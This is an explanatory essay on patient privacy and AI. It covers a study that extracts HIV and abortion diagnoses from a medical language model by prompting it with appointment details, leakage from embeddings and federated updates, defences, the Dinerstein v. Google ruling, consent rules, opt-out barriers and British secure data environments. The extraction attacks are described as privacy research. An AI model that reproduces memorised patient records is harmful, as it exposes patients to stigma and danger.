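### The family practice model

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) asked what someone could extract from a medical language model if they knew only what an acquaintance, a pharmacist or a relative might know about a patient. One of the researchers, Emily Alsentzer, had released ClinicalBERT's weights in 2019.

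Researchers continued training Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model with public weights, on notes from the American Family Cohort, a national collection of primary care records. The training set had 378,035 notes on 26,948 patients from 192 small family practices, written between 2019 and 2025. The researchers left names, birth dates and everything else in the notes. Training took under three days on four graphics processors, a setup many hospitals could afford. Stanford's ethics board waived the requirement for patient consent, which was also waived for MIMIC.

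Every patient had at least one of six conditions whose disclosure can cause serious harm: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion. Ronaghi and colleagues prompted the model with increasing amounts of information about a patient and had it write a note. The table gives the AUROC for abortion and HIV at each level of information.

| What the attacker knows | Who might know it | Abortion | HIV |
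|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | An acquaintance | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same, with the patient's name | An acquaintance | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same, with some of the patient's medicines | A pharmacist or carer | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, birth date, date of last visit, clinician and practice | Billing staff, or anyone who sees an appointment reminder | 0.91 | 0.82 |
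| The appointment details and the reason for the visit | Someone with a leaked piece of the note | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| All of that and the account of the current illness | Someone with a larger piece | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Ruth's husband knows everything in the first two rows. If her doctor's appointment reminders still went to an email account they had shared, he would also have the information in the fourth row.

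With only public facts, the model did no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.53 across the six conditions. With the appointment details, the average was 0.74. HIV and abortion leaked most, while depression reached only 0.58, perhaps because it comes up in so many notes that a mention of it means little.

The model could have inferred some of this without memorising any patient's records. For instance, a patient's age and sex affect how likely she is to have had an abortion. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore built a group of 400 patients for each condition, half in the training data and half outside it. About half of each group had the condition, and the researchers matched patients on age, sex and number of notes. If the model were only inferring from the prompt, it should do equally well on patients inside and outside the training data.

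With public facts, the model did about as well on patients outside the training data as on those in it. With the appointment details, the average AUROC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data, and the gap was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. That puts the AUROC at about 0.50, or chance, for HIV patients whose notes the model had never trained on. The two groups of HIV patients were imperfectly matched, with noticeably different mixes of men and women, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

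### What an AUROC of 0.91 means here

These AUROCs cover only the outputs that mentioned the condition. With the appointment details, the outputs mentioned it for 76 of the 200 training patients in the abortion group and 62 of the 200 in the HIV group. Based on the published figures, the outputs correctly attributed an abortion to about 58 of the 101 patients who had had one, and HIV to about 31 of the 91 who had it. They wrongly attributed an abortion to about one patient and HIV to nobody.

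So the attack missed most of the patients with HIV, but the attacker could believe nearly every positive answer, unlike in the NYU experiment.

That reliability might not hold outside the test, because almost half the test patients had HIV, compared with only 0.9 per cent of all the patients in the training data. Suppose the model wrongly labelled 1 per cent of patients without HIV as having it, a rate that a test on 109 such patients could easily miss. Among 10,000 patients, it would then correctly identify about 31 as having HIV and wrongly identify 99. An attacker with one target would have to weigh the answer against how likely the diagnosis already was. Ruth's husband might not do that, and a false answer could put a woman in as much danger as a true one.

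The layout of the prompt may also explain part of the jump between the third and fourth rows of the table. For the first three levels, Ronaghi and colleagues gave the model some facts followed by the words "patient note:". They gave the appointment details as the heading of the patient's real last note, in the format used throughout the training data, so the model received almost exactly a string it had trained on. They didn't test the same facts in another layout. A husband with a reminder email would have to guess the format, but anyone who had seen a printed note from the practice would know it.

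The scores also depend on who judges the outputs. Ronaghi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to decide whether each generated note revealed the condition, and one of them checked 300 of its decisions. Its decisions matched the reviewer's 85 per cent of the time, but 19 of its 51 positive decisions were wrong, mostly because it had inferred an illness from symptoms alone. The team then reviewed all 1,084 positive decisions that rested only on symptoms and reversed 890. The published results use the corrected decisions. Other developers who use an automated judge for this test should expect to do the same checking.

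### Templates and copied notes

Ronaghi and colleagues also measured copying, counting a token as copied if it belonged to a run of at least 30 tokens that appeared word for word in the patient's training notes. Copied text made up 4.8 per cent of the average output when the prompt contained only public facts, and 85.6 per cent when it included the appointment details, the reason for the visit and the account of the illness.

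The appointment details were enough to produce at least one copied run in 95.9 per cent of outputs. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.8 notes, so the date of one visit could reveal text from notes on several others. An attacker who knew when Ruth last had a flu jab might get back a note about her marriage.

More copying doesn't mean more disclosure, though. The two prompts that included part of the note gave average AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.71, slightly below the 0.74 for appointment details alone. One likely reason is that a model given more of the latest note keeps to the subject of that visit, such as a sore knee.

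Much of the copied text also reflects how the software formats notes and reveals nothing about the patient. Family doctors fill in templates, and a typical line reads "negative for chest pain, shortness of breath". Template text and appointment details together made up 36 per cent of the copied tokens. In the part of the note that lists symptoms by body system, the share was about 87 per cent. About 45 per cent of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes, and about 5 per cent appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients.

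The 30-token rule can also understate harm. In Ruth's summary, the sentence about the wine and her husband has about 20 tokens, so a model could repeat it exactly without adding to the score. This is why Ronaghi and colleagues measured diagnoses separately.

Doctors often start a new note by copying the last one forward and editing it. If Ruth's doctor did this at ten visits, the sentence about her drinking would be in ten notes, and a model that went through the data three times would train on it 30 times. Earlier research has found that models memorise repeated text more readily. Among the memorised passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5 per cent appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues conclude that copying forward probably increases memorisation. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because we would also need to know how often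 the text that the model didn't memorise was repeated.

Repetition, too, explains only part of memorisation. For *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich orthopaedics department. How often a name appeared in the summaries explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often they could extract it. Names in document headings were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step ten times as large.

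The difference may come from the task. Szep and colleagues trained their models to write follow-up plans, so the names were in the input but the models never had to predict them. In the American Family Cohort experiment, the model had to predict every word of the note, including the name at the top. A hospital that wants a summarising tool can train it the first way.

### How typical the model was

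The experiment is close to a worst case, partly because the notes still had names and dates in them, so a prompt could pick out one patient. De-identifying the notes before training would have removed the appointment details that worked so well in prompts. The poor results from public facts suggest that a patient's job, age and number of children wouldn't be enough to replace those details. But nobody tested a description as distinctive as a school bus driver with porphyria.

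The model also trained for longer than it needed to. Its error on held-out patients was lowest after the first pass through the notes and rose after the second and third, while its error on the training notes kept falling. This usually means a model is learning the particular examples at the expense of general patterns. A developer who stopped at the lowest held-out error would have kept the version from the first pass, which probably leaked less, but Ronaghi and colleagues report results only for the version from the third.

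Stopping training early may not be enough to prevent copying. Li and colleagues tracked a model through ten training passes over the Yale records. Copying had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, but the error on held-out records kept falling until the seventh. Stopping at the seventh pass, as normal practice would suggest, would give a copying rate of 7.5 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent at the tenth.

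Ronaghi and colleagues deliberately chose only patients with sensitive diagnoses to estimate an upper limit on the possible harm. The possible harm would be smaller in an ordinary practice, where most notes concern routine matters such as coughs and blood pressure.

They also tested the model without the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. That training might stop a model from continuing a note word for word, or it might make the model more likely to answer a direct question about a patient. They present their results, which come from one model and one set of notes, as evidence that such leakage can happen, not as an estimate of how much to expect elsewhere.

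Even so, the people with appointment details include ordinary clinic staff. If a clinic gave them such a model, any of them could query it about a neighbour. Electronic record systems normally log who opens a patient's chart, but a model that reproduces the chart from its parameters would bypass that log.

### Leakage from vectors and training updates

A system can leak information about patients even if no one reads the text it generates. A language model turns each note it processes into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A hospital might store one vector per note so that staff can search for similar cases, and might protect the vectors less carefully than the notes.

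Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, tested what such vectors reveal. They had Llama 3.1 8B read MIMIC-IV discharge summaries and write the Brief Hospital Course. For each patient they saved two vectors, one from the last token of the prompt and one averaged over all its tokens. They then trained a separate program to predict the patient's recorded race from the vector alone. The five racial groups were equal in size, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

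The program identified a patient's recorded race correctly about 32 per cent of the time from the averaged vector and about 23 per cent of the time from the last-token vector. An attacker would learn little about one patient from either, and hospital staff can usually see this information anyway. Liu and colleagues chose race as a test case. It is not known whether a vector would reveal HIV or a drinking problem more easily, and this matters to a hospital that plans to send vectors to an outside search company.

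The text of a summary can leak as much as the vectors do. A program that read the model's summaries guessed race correctly 30 per cent of the time, and it did equally well on summaries that doctors wrote. Protecting the vectors would therefore achieve little if the same people could read the summaries.

Training updates can also leak text from notes. In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own notes and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* describes a test in which a dishonest server rebuilt sentences from those changes. With GPT-2 and discharge notes, it recovered 65 per cent of sentences exactly when each update covered 64 examples, and 27 per cent when each covered 256. Covering more examples per update therefore helps, but hospitals still have to trust whoever runs the server.

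### Defences and their cost

The simplest defence is to keep patients' notes out of the training data. A hospital can instead use a general model that looks up the relevant notes when needed, so the usual rules about who may open a record still apply. The hospital then gives up whatever the training would have added, which at Yale was about six percentage points of diagnostic accuracy. Hospitals might disagree about whether that gain justifies a small risk.

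A hospital that trains on notes can remove names first, though de-identification software makes errors. The hospital can also delete repeated passages. Li and colleagues recommend this for template text, and the results from the family practices suggest doing the same for passages that doctors copied forward. The model should lose little medical knowledge, because extra copies of a sentence contain no new information.

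Szep and colleagues compared four ways of suppressing names during or after training, using models with about 1 billion parameters. They gave the model the 50 tokens before a name in a Munich summary and checked whether it produced the name. The threat was small to begin with, as the model produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. When they also supplied the name's first letter, the count rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but both totals involved only 15 different names.

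The researchers also counted any output that matched a name in the summaries. The model produced 1,940 matches before fine-tuning, presumably because many Germans share the same names. Anyone who reports how many names a model "leaked" should run the same test on a model that never trained on the notes.

The defences worked unevenly:

- Preference training gives the model pairs of passages, one with the names masked and one without, and trains it to favour the masked version. Unlearning makes chosen names less likely in the output. These two gave the steadiest balance between privacy and performance, but both need a good sample of the names to suppress.
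- A penalty for predicting names, applied during training, kept the model good at its task but left more names in place.
- Differentially private training cut the wider count of matching names by more than 60 per cent, the best result on that measure, but was unstable and sometimes left the model producing repetitive text.

Using differential privacy and preference training together didn't combine their strengths. Jagannatha and colleagues had found a harsher trade-off in 2021, when the noise needed for a strong mathematical privacy guarantee left BERT worse at predicting clinical text than if it had never trained on any.

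It's also unclear whether suppressing a name erases it from the model or only makes the model less likely to output it. This matters most when developers publish the weights, because anyone can then train the model further. Ordinary further training doesn't reliably remove what a model has memorised. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a medical model on exam questions, the original and fine-tuned versions shared up to 87 per cent of the passages memorised from clinical guidelines.

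Liu and colleagues tried to protect stored vectors by training the summarising model so that a second program could not predict race from the last-token vector. The program's correct guesses from that vector fell from 23 to 20 per cent, which is chance, with almost no loss in summary quality. But it could still predict race correctly from the averaged vector 32 per cent of the time, and targeting that vector instead reduced this only to 31 per cent. Applying the method more strongly to the last-token vector roughly halved the summaries' score for overlap with the doctors' versions, and training for too long brought back some of the leakage. Telling the model to be neutral about demographics left the leakage in place and led it to use words such as "race" in nearly half of its summaries.

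None of these methods makes a model safe to publish without testing, and the test results may also affect whether European law treats the model itself as personal data. Ronaghi and colleagues have released their code so other developers can run the same test. It requires the training notes and a list of the template phrases in the developer's own notes, and that list is easy to write. A hospital that buys a model trained on another hospital's patients wouldn't have the training notes, so it would have to rely on the seller to run the test.

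## Dinerstein v. Google: sharing notes with companies without consent

A technology company that builds a model to predict the needs of a hospital's patients needs records to train it on. In December 2016 the University of Chicago agreed to give Google the records of every adult its medical centre had treated between January 2010 and June 2016. Matt Dinerstein, one of those patients, sued the university and Google in 2019. He lost in 2020 and again on appeal in 2023, but neither court decided whether the transfer was lawful. Both dismissed the case before anyone gave evidence, so they based their decisions on Dinerstein's allegations and the documents he relied on.

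### What Google received

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois wrote in *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020) that the project aimed to predict hospital readmissions and other medical events. The university agreed to remove names and other direct identifiers, but it included dates of service and free-text notes. The University of California, San Francisco, supplied records for the same study without dates of service or free-text notes.

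The data use agreement let Google use the records only to pick out key medical information, build predictive models and test them. It barred Google from identifying any patient. In return for the records, the university got a permanent licence to use the trained models and their predictions in its non-commercial research. Google applied for a patent on a system that uses health records to predict medical events.

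Dinerstein was in the hospital from 4 to 7 June 2015 and for two nights from 25 June. He said that his phone's Google apps had sent the company his location during both stays, so Google could match his movements to the dates in the records. According to Troutman's *Google Health's Partnerships Raise Privacy Concerns*, he also argued that the dates and notes put the transfer outside Safe Harbor.

The attack Dinerstein described would probably work. Suppose the hospital admitted 60 adults on 4 June and six of them went home on the 7th. Google would have six candidates, and the dates of his second stay would almost certainly narrow them to one. Shifting the dates, as MIMIC does, would have made this harder, although the 18-day gap between his stays would still be visible. But he never alleged that Google had tried the attack.

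### A broken promise without damages

At each admission, Dinerstein signed a form agreeing that the hospital could share his medical information for research that its ethics board had approved and found to pose minimal risk. The form said he would not be paid, even if the research had commercial value. In a separate privacy notice, the hospital promised to get written permission before selling his information.

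Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer of the district court found part of Dinerstein's contract claim plausible. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, but she held that a patient can sue a hospital that broke a contractual promise to obey HIPAA. Under HIPAA, a hospital sells protected health information if it gets anything in return for it, directly or indirectly, and she thought the licence to use Google's models appeared to count as something in return. If so, the hospital needed his written permission.

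However, a contract claim in Illinois also requires damages. Dinerstein said he had overpaid, because the price of his care included confidentiality, but he couldn't say how much of the price that was. He also asked for a royalty, and Pallmeyer replied that he had no property right in his medical information. Illinois courts rarely award damages for distress over a broken contract. Pallmeyer therefore dismissed the claim even though the hospital might have broken its promise.

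Dinerstein's privacy claim failed because Illinois law on intrusion covers prying, such as wiretapping or peering through windows, and the hospital already held the records lawfully. He recast the claim as a breach of medical confidentiality, which courts in Vermont and Connecticut recognise. Illinois courts had not recognised such a claim, and Pallmeyer declined to do so.

### Why fear of re-identification was not an injury

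The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, dismissed the case for a different reason, holding that Dinerstein lacked standing. To have standing in federal court, a person must have a "concrete" injury that has already happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that the court can remedy. In the opinion (FindLaw's *Dinerstein v. Google*), the judges considered each injury Dinerstein claimed and found that none qualified.

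Dinerstein argued that the transfer itself had invaded his privacy, whether or not Google ever identified him. The court compared this alleged harm with those that American courts have long recognised. The closest was publicising someone's private life, but Dinerstein could cite no case in which anonymised information had been enough to support such a claim.

Dinerstein replied that the notes weren't properly anonymised. He cited a 2017 talk in which one of the university's informatics officers described how a patient's age, home and relatives can remain in "de-identified" text. The court answered that the talk was about typical methods, and that Dinerstein hadn't connected those flaws to the method the hospital had used. The court's finding that the complaint lacked detail doesn't show that the notes were safe. Dinerstein would have struggled to supply more detail because he couldn't see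 what Google had received.

The court then considered the risk that Google would identify Dinerstein later. Under a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, nobody can claim damages for a risk that hasn't yet caused harm. A risk can justify an order to stop the defendant, but only if the harm is imminent. The court found that it wasn't, because the agreement banned re-identification and Dinerstein hadn't alleged that Google had attempted or intended it. The judges contrasted this with thefts of credit card numbers, where victims can sue before any fraud occurs because thieves steal the numbers to use them.

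The court was right that Google had no obvious motive to look for Matt Dinerstein, but its reasoning is weaker because a patient wouldn't know if a company re-identified him on its own computers. Dinerstein would need evidence that only Google had, and he couldn't get it through the courts without first having standing. The ban on re-identification that reassured the judges was Google's promise to the university, which would have had the same difficulty finding out whether Google had kept it.

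The claims about money failed too. The court said the hospital had not charged a separate "patient-confidentiality fee", and that medical records in Illinois belong to the provider. The university's gain was not enough, because Dinerstein had to show that he had lost something himself.

Dinerstein finally argued that a breach of contract is an injury in itself. The court disagreed, but the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, had accepted that view in 2022, so a similar patient in Houston might have had standing to sue. The court did not decide the merits of his claims, and the judges noted that new kinds of state-law claims belong in state courts, which have their own rules on standing.

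### When American law requires no consent

The appeal court called the records "anonymized", but they would not count as de-identified under HIPAA's Safe Harbor because they contained full dates. Hospitals have other ways to share such records for research without asking patients. The table shows what would remain of the ten identifiers in Ruth's note under each one.

| Route | What the hospital must do | Identifiers left in Ruth's note | What it may charge |
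|---|---|---|---|
| De-identified data | Meet Safe Harbor or Expert Determination | None under Safe Harbor | Any price |
| Limited data set | Remove 16 direct identifiers and sign a data use agreement | Birth date, three other dates, the town | Its costs |
| Waiver of consent | Get approval from an ethics board | Whatever the board allows | Its costs |

A limited data set may include birth date, sex and full ZIP code, the three details that Sweeney used to find Governor Weld's record. The protection therefore comes mostly from the data use agreement, which requires the recipient to use the data only as agreed, safeguard it, report any misuse, hold its contractors to the same terms, and not identify or contact the patients.

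Pallmeyer thought the Chicago transfer appeared to meet the conditions for a limited data set. The published study also reported that each hospital's ethics board had approved the research with a waiver or an exemption. The licence remained a problem because a hospital that shares identifiable records for research without patients' permission may accept only a reasonable fee to cover its costs. The appeal court did not consider this point.

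Under HIPAA's rule on payment, a hospital that removes the dates from Ruth's note can sell it to anyone at any price, but a hospital that shares the note with its dates for a medical study can charge only enough to cover its costs. HIPAA thus restricts sales according to how easily someone could identify the patient, and it doesn't protect a patient who objects to the sale itself.

### What an ethics board must find

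Before a board can waive HIPAA's requirement for the patient's permission, the Privacy Rule requires it to find that:

- the study poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, because the researchers have adequate plans to protect the identifiers and to destroy them as early as the research allows, and have promised in writing not to reuse or pass on the information except in limited cases;
- they could not practicably do the study without the waiver;
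- they could not practicably do it without the protected health information.

Most federally funded research must also satisfy the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects. Under this rule, a waiver of consent must also not harm patients' rights or welfare, and researchers must need the information in identifiable form. They should also tell patients about the study afterwards where appropriate.

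A board would usually find it impracticable to get consent from everyone treated over six and a half years, since some will have died and many will have moved. The finding of minimal risk is harder to justify. The NYU experiment showed that risk depends heavily on whether the attacker has a list of patients with dates, and Google's location data could serve as such a list. A board should therefore ask what else the recipient knows about the same people, though neither set of criteria mentions this directly. A board might reasonably approve a transfer to a university that it would refuse to Google.

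The Common Rule also provides for telling patients afterwards, so boards have an option between requiring consent and telling patients nothing. A hospital could write to living patients or publish a list of the companies that have its patients' records.

### What happened at Weill Cornell

Researchers can also bypass these safeguards. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) describes a notice that Weill Cornell Medicine in New York published on 5 November 2026. On 6 September, the institution found out that people it has not named had entered patient information into AI tools for radiology research without the patients' permission, which broke its privacy policies.

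The data came from Weill Cornell's imaging service and from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital. It included medical record numbers, scan identification numbers, dates and times of service, names of clinicians and facilities, diagnoses, treatment plans and past procedures. It did not include patients' names, contact details, Social Security numbers or financial information. Weill Cornell found no evidence that unauthorised people had seen the data or that anyone had misused it. It suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training.

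An outsider would find it hard to turn a record number into a name without the hospital's system, so the risk to most patients was probably small. But the data could not have qualified as a limited data set, which may not contain record numbers. The request for deletion also suggests that someone outside the institution held a copy, in which case Weill Cornell has to trust them to delete it.

Much the same work might have been legal with a board's waiver. The patients would have known no more about it, but the board would first have examined the plan for protecting the data.

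Ethics board approval doesn't prevent accidents, though. Loma Linda University Health (2026) reported that on 25 May someone working on an approved study mistakenly uploaded a file to an outside AI platform. The file may have included record numbers, birth dates and details of orthopaedic care, and the hospital had to ask for its deletion.

### The argument over asking patients

One argument for asking patients is that it gives them control over their records. Dinerstein had agreed to "research", but the form didn't mention Google, and someone who needs a hospital bed can't easily argue over wording. The Markup's *The form asked my permission to share my health data* (2026) reports that researchers consistently find people largely willing to share health data for specific uses and least comfortable with broad, open-ended consent. If so, many Chicago patients might have agreed to a clear request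 to use their notes to predict readmissions. That weakens the claim that asking would wreck research, but it also means that most of them probably lost little by not being asked.

The objection about profit is weaker when applied to a single patient. In a hypothetical sale of 200,000 patients' records for $2 million, each patient's share would be $10. The value comes from pooling the notes, so it makes more sense for the hospital to bargain on behalf of all its patients. The hospital could insist on free use of any resulting tool in their care. The University of Chicago's licence covered only its own non-commercial research.

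The effect on patients' trust is harder to weigh. Patients who fear exposure may confide less in their doctors, though most would probably never hear of a transfer like the University of Chicago's. But if they do find out, a hospital that relied on their not knowing will struggle to defend its decision.

Defenders of waivers are only partly right that asking patients for consent is impossible at this scale. At ten minutes each, asking all 364,627 patients in MIMIC-IV would take about 61,000 hours, or a year's work for some 30 people. A large hospital could do this, though it would be expensive, and the bigger obstacle is patients the hospital can't reach. Scale is mostly not a problem for new patients, because hospitals already collect signatures at admission and could add a separate question about research.

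Another objection to requiring consent is that it would bias the data. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients drink heavily. If 90 per cent of the others agree to share their notes but only half of the heavy drinkers do, the data will include 8,100 of the others and 500 heavy drinkers. The drinkers' share falls from 10 per cent to 5.8 per cent, and a model would have fewer examples of the patients it might most need to recognise. This is a serious drawback. Still, the records of a single hospital are already unrepresentative, and waiving consent can't correct the bias that arises when patients say less because they don't trust the hospital.

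The strongest reply is that later patients benefit. A tool that spots porphyria early could save another patient like Ruth from a seizure. But this argument, like Nigam Shah's for a duty to share, supports the Chicago study more strongly than it supports a company's exclusive rights in the software, because the researchers published the study's results.

The case for waivers is good for old records but much weaker for new ones. A reasonable compromise would be to include patients by default, tell them plainly which organisations get their records and let them refuse. Companies that already hold detailed data about the same people should need explicit consent. This compromise depends on patients having an effective way to refuse. Patients of Britain's health service have one in the national opt-out, but American patients often do not.

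### Saying no in practice

In October 2025 Alex Rosenblat, a privacy researcher who reports for The Markup, booked a video appointment with a women's clinic in Virginia. According to the check-in form, signing would let the clinic share Rosenblat's records through a health information exchange, a network that lets providers look up one another's patients. The form listed refusal as an option but didn't link to the refusal form. The only choice was "I accept", and pressing "Continue" without selecting it produced an error message. Rosenblat emailed the clinic's management company, which agreed the next day to block the sharing.

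The legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz calls this a dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Most patients would probably have clicked "I accept". Several patients Rosenblat interviewed feared that if they objected, staff would see them as difficult and their care would be affected.

Most of this is legal. States such as New York and Florida require a patient's explicit consent before providers use an exchange, while Arizona and Maryland allow sharing by default if patients can opt out. Virginia has no rule of its own, so only HIPAA applies, which allows the sharing. HIPAA requires a clinic to ask patients to acknowledge receiving its privacy notice, but if a patient doesn't sign, the clinic need only record why. HHS told The Markup that the rule does not prohibit clinics from requiring a signature. In 2021 HHS proposed dropping the acknowledgement,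 and in 2026 it was still working on the final rule.

Health record exchanges help doctors treat patients whose records are scattered across several hospitals. They can also reveal a patient's abortion to providers in a state that bans it. The Markup describes a company that admitted it obtained records by pretending they were for treatment and passed them to injury lawyers.

*They said I could opt out of sharing my health data* (2026) describes Rosenblat's attempt to opt out at a major hospital that uses MyChart, a portal where patients see their records. The attempt involved a notary, and employees gave wrong information. Rosenblat says the hospital didn't honour its own policies. In 2022, Shira Fischer, a doctor in Boston, wanted speech therapy for her child, but the clinic wouldn't go ahead unless she let it record the sessions for training. She found another therapist.

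These individual accounts can't show how often refusals fail, but they fit the broader complaint in The Markup's *All my best tips on how to opt out of data sharing* (2026) that providers often tell patients they can opt out but don't explain how. The law professor Stacey Tovino suggests requiring a link to the refusal form in the sentence after the one that mentions the right to refuse, which would cost very little.

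Even a perfect opt-out from an exchange would not have helped Dinerstein, because the university gave his records to Google directly. Research needs a separate opt-out, and a patient who has refused one kind of sharing may wrongly assume that the refusal covers the other.

### Patients who give their own records to a chatbot

Since January 2026, Americans have been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT Health, a service from OpenAI. Unlike Dinerstein, these patients choose to share their records, but they lose the HIPAA protection he kept. HIPAA binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but not a company that receives a record from the patient.

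In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, warns that sharing records this way removes their HIPAA protection. This applies only to OpenAI's copy, since the hospital's copy stays protected. Geoghegan adds that OpenAI can change its terms at any time. In EPIC's *Your AI doctor doesn't have to follow the same privacy rules* (2026), she says that no general federal law stops companies from selling data brokers health information that HIPAA doesn't cover.

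EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) quotes an article saying that a hospital can't sell a diagnosis to an advertiser but OpenAI faces no such federal limit. This is right about HIPAA, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, including by breaking their own privacy promises, and some states restrict the sale of health data. HIPAA would also apply to OpenAI if it processed notes for a hospital as a contractor.

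The service could be useful to Ruth, because many common drugs can trigger attacks of porphyria, and a chatbot with her record could warn her about a new prescription, even at midnight. She might sensibly decide that this is worth the risk. But she would also be sharing, without asking Megan, that Megan may have inherited the disorder. If Ruth's husband could still get into her account, he could ask the chatbot where she was sleeping.

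## CRIS and Foresight: opt-outs and secure environments in the British health service

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) increasingly has researchers work inside secure data environments, which patient records never leave, whereas the University of Chicago sent its notes to Google. Patients in England can also register a national opt-out from research. CRIS, an archive of psychiatric notes in London, has let researchers search its notes inside such an environment since 2008. Foresight, a model trained on the coded records of about 57 million people, also stayed inside a secure environment, but NHS England paused the project three weeks after its developers announced it.

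### Psychiatric notes behind the hospital's firewall

The Clinical Record Interactive Search, or CRIS, is a research copy of the records of the South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust, which provides mental health care to about 1.3 million people in four London boroughs. The trust developed it in 2007 and 2008, and soon added software that extracts facts from text, because the coded fields in a psychiatric record contain little information. According to *Smoking and obsessive–compulsive symptoms in patients with schizophrenia*, the trust's register now covers more than 500,000 people. *Improving our understanding of the social determinants of mental health* describes free text that includes letters, care plans, routine notes and papers about detentions under the Mental Health Act, which would be among the most damaging medical documents if exposed.

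Software removes identifiers before researchers see the text. It has an advantage over most tools tested on i2b2 because the trust's record system stores each patient's name in a separate field. The software can search for that name in the patient's letters instead of inferring which words are names. Ford and colleagues report recall and precision of 98 per cent, and a similar Australian system removed every patient name in its test. The method probably helps less with the names of other people, such as a daughter or a neighbour, which may appear only in the text.

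The research copy of the records sits behind the same firewall as the live ones. A patient-led group designed the security rules. A patient-led committee reviews every application to use the data and reports to the trust's Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for patient confidentiality. According to *Using routine clinical and administrative data to produce a dataset of attendances*, a mental health service user chairs the committee, and patients can ask the trust to remove their data from CRIS.

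Researchers who want notes to develop software must fill in a detailed form explaining why they need the text, how much and what kind, where they will process it and how long they will keep it. Researchers have used CRIS to build more than 100 text-reading programs and publish over 300 papers.

Akrivia Health, a company that grew out of an Oxford University research programme, runs a similar service for 20 mental health trusts. Each trust decides what data the company extracts and can apply patients' opt-outs at that point. Akrivia's staff use de-identified text to build programs that produce tables, but researchers usually see only the tables.

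### The Five Safes

CRIS and Akrivia both follow the Five Safes, a set of principles that spread to British health research from the Office for National Statistics. Each deals with a different way that a study could go wrong:

- Safe data: staff remove identifiers and give researchers only the records their project needs.
- Safe projects: somebody other than the researchers decides whether the study is a proper use of the records.
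- Safe people: researchers take training, and both they and their employers sign an agreement.
- Safe settings: researchers work on the custodian's computers, where they can't freely copy records out or bring other datasets in, and where the custodian can audit what they do.
- Safe outputs: staff check results before they leave. They might hold back a table showing that one 52-year-old bus driver in a small town has porphyria.

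Ford and colleagues compare a secure environment to a reference library, where people read the books on the premises. MIMIC is more like a lending library that can't make anyone return a book, whereas the custodian of a secure environment can cut off access at any time.

A secure environment also makes the attack from the NYU experiment much harder, because the attacker needed a list of named patients to match against the notes, and a researcher would have to smuggle one in. Researchers could still recognise a neighbour in the notes from what they already know about that person.

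### How low is the risk?

Ford and colleagues argue that the risk of re-identification in such an environment is extremely low. They multiply three probabilities:

risk = (chance that software misses an identifier) × (chance that an attacker recognises it as real) × (chance that the attacker gets in)

The paper bases its first estimate on the best de-identification tools, which miss 1 to 3 per cent of identifiers. It puts the second close to zero because its formula assumes that surrogates hide the names left in the notes. It also puts the third near zero, since an attacker would need an approved project, training and a trusted employer. Some of the paper's authors work for Akrivia or the South London trust, so they are partly judging their own systems.

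The first number is the chance of missing one identifier, but a psychiatric patient's record might contain 200. If software misses 1 per cent of them, an archive of 500,000 such records would still contain about a million identifiers, so a leak somewhere in the archive is practically certain.

The risk depends heavily on whether the reader already has access to the records. Suppose de-identification misses 1 per cent of identifiers, a reader recognises a quarter of those left, as in the tougher of the two tests by Carrell and Malin's team, and an outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of getting in, which is an invented figure. The outsider's chance of seeing and recognising any single identifier is then one in 400,000. For a record with 200 identifiers, a reader has about a 39 per cent chance of spotting at least one real one, so the outsider's risk rises to about one in 2,500. An approved researcher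 already has access, so the risk stays at 39 per cent.

These figures overstate the risk, because a stray first name rarely identifies anyone and most of the readers' guesses in the harder test were wrong. The calculation mainly shows that the formula's result depends almost entirely on assuming that no insider is an attacker.

The formula also leaves out what a reader can still infer when the software has missed nothing. This is odd, because Ford and colleagues themselves give the example of the patient on the 14th floor with a broken lift. They also describe a study of a year's discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals, which found that details such as a divorce or the ages of someone's children reveal little alone but become riskier when several records describe the same patient. That matters for CRIS, which holds years of notes on some patients.

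The third assumption is that the environment is secure. UK Biobank, which keeps health data on volunteers for researchers, says it follows the Five Safes. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, UK Biobank's analysis platform had a function for downloading all the data, and copies turned up online. medConfidential is a campaign group and the article is scathing, but the download function illustrates how an organisation can adopt all five principles and still use software that breaks one of them.

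Ford and colleagues support their claim that harm is rare with an American study of more than 90 million health records leaked or hacked between 2019 and 2021, which found no case of re-identification or harm. The study is weak evidence because most of the records came from ordinary hospital servers and emails, and a thief who has records with names on them doesn't need to re-identify anyone. Their stronger evidence is that they know of no patient in Britain harmed by shared health data.

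The risk from strangers seems very low in a system like CRIS. The remaining risk comes mostly from approved researchers who happen to know a patient, and the best protections against that are limiting how many people read the notes and logging what they read.

### Asking the public about free text

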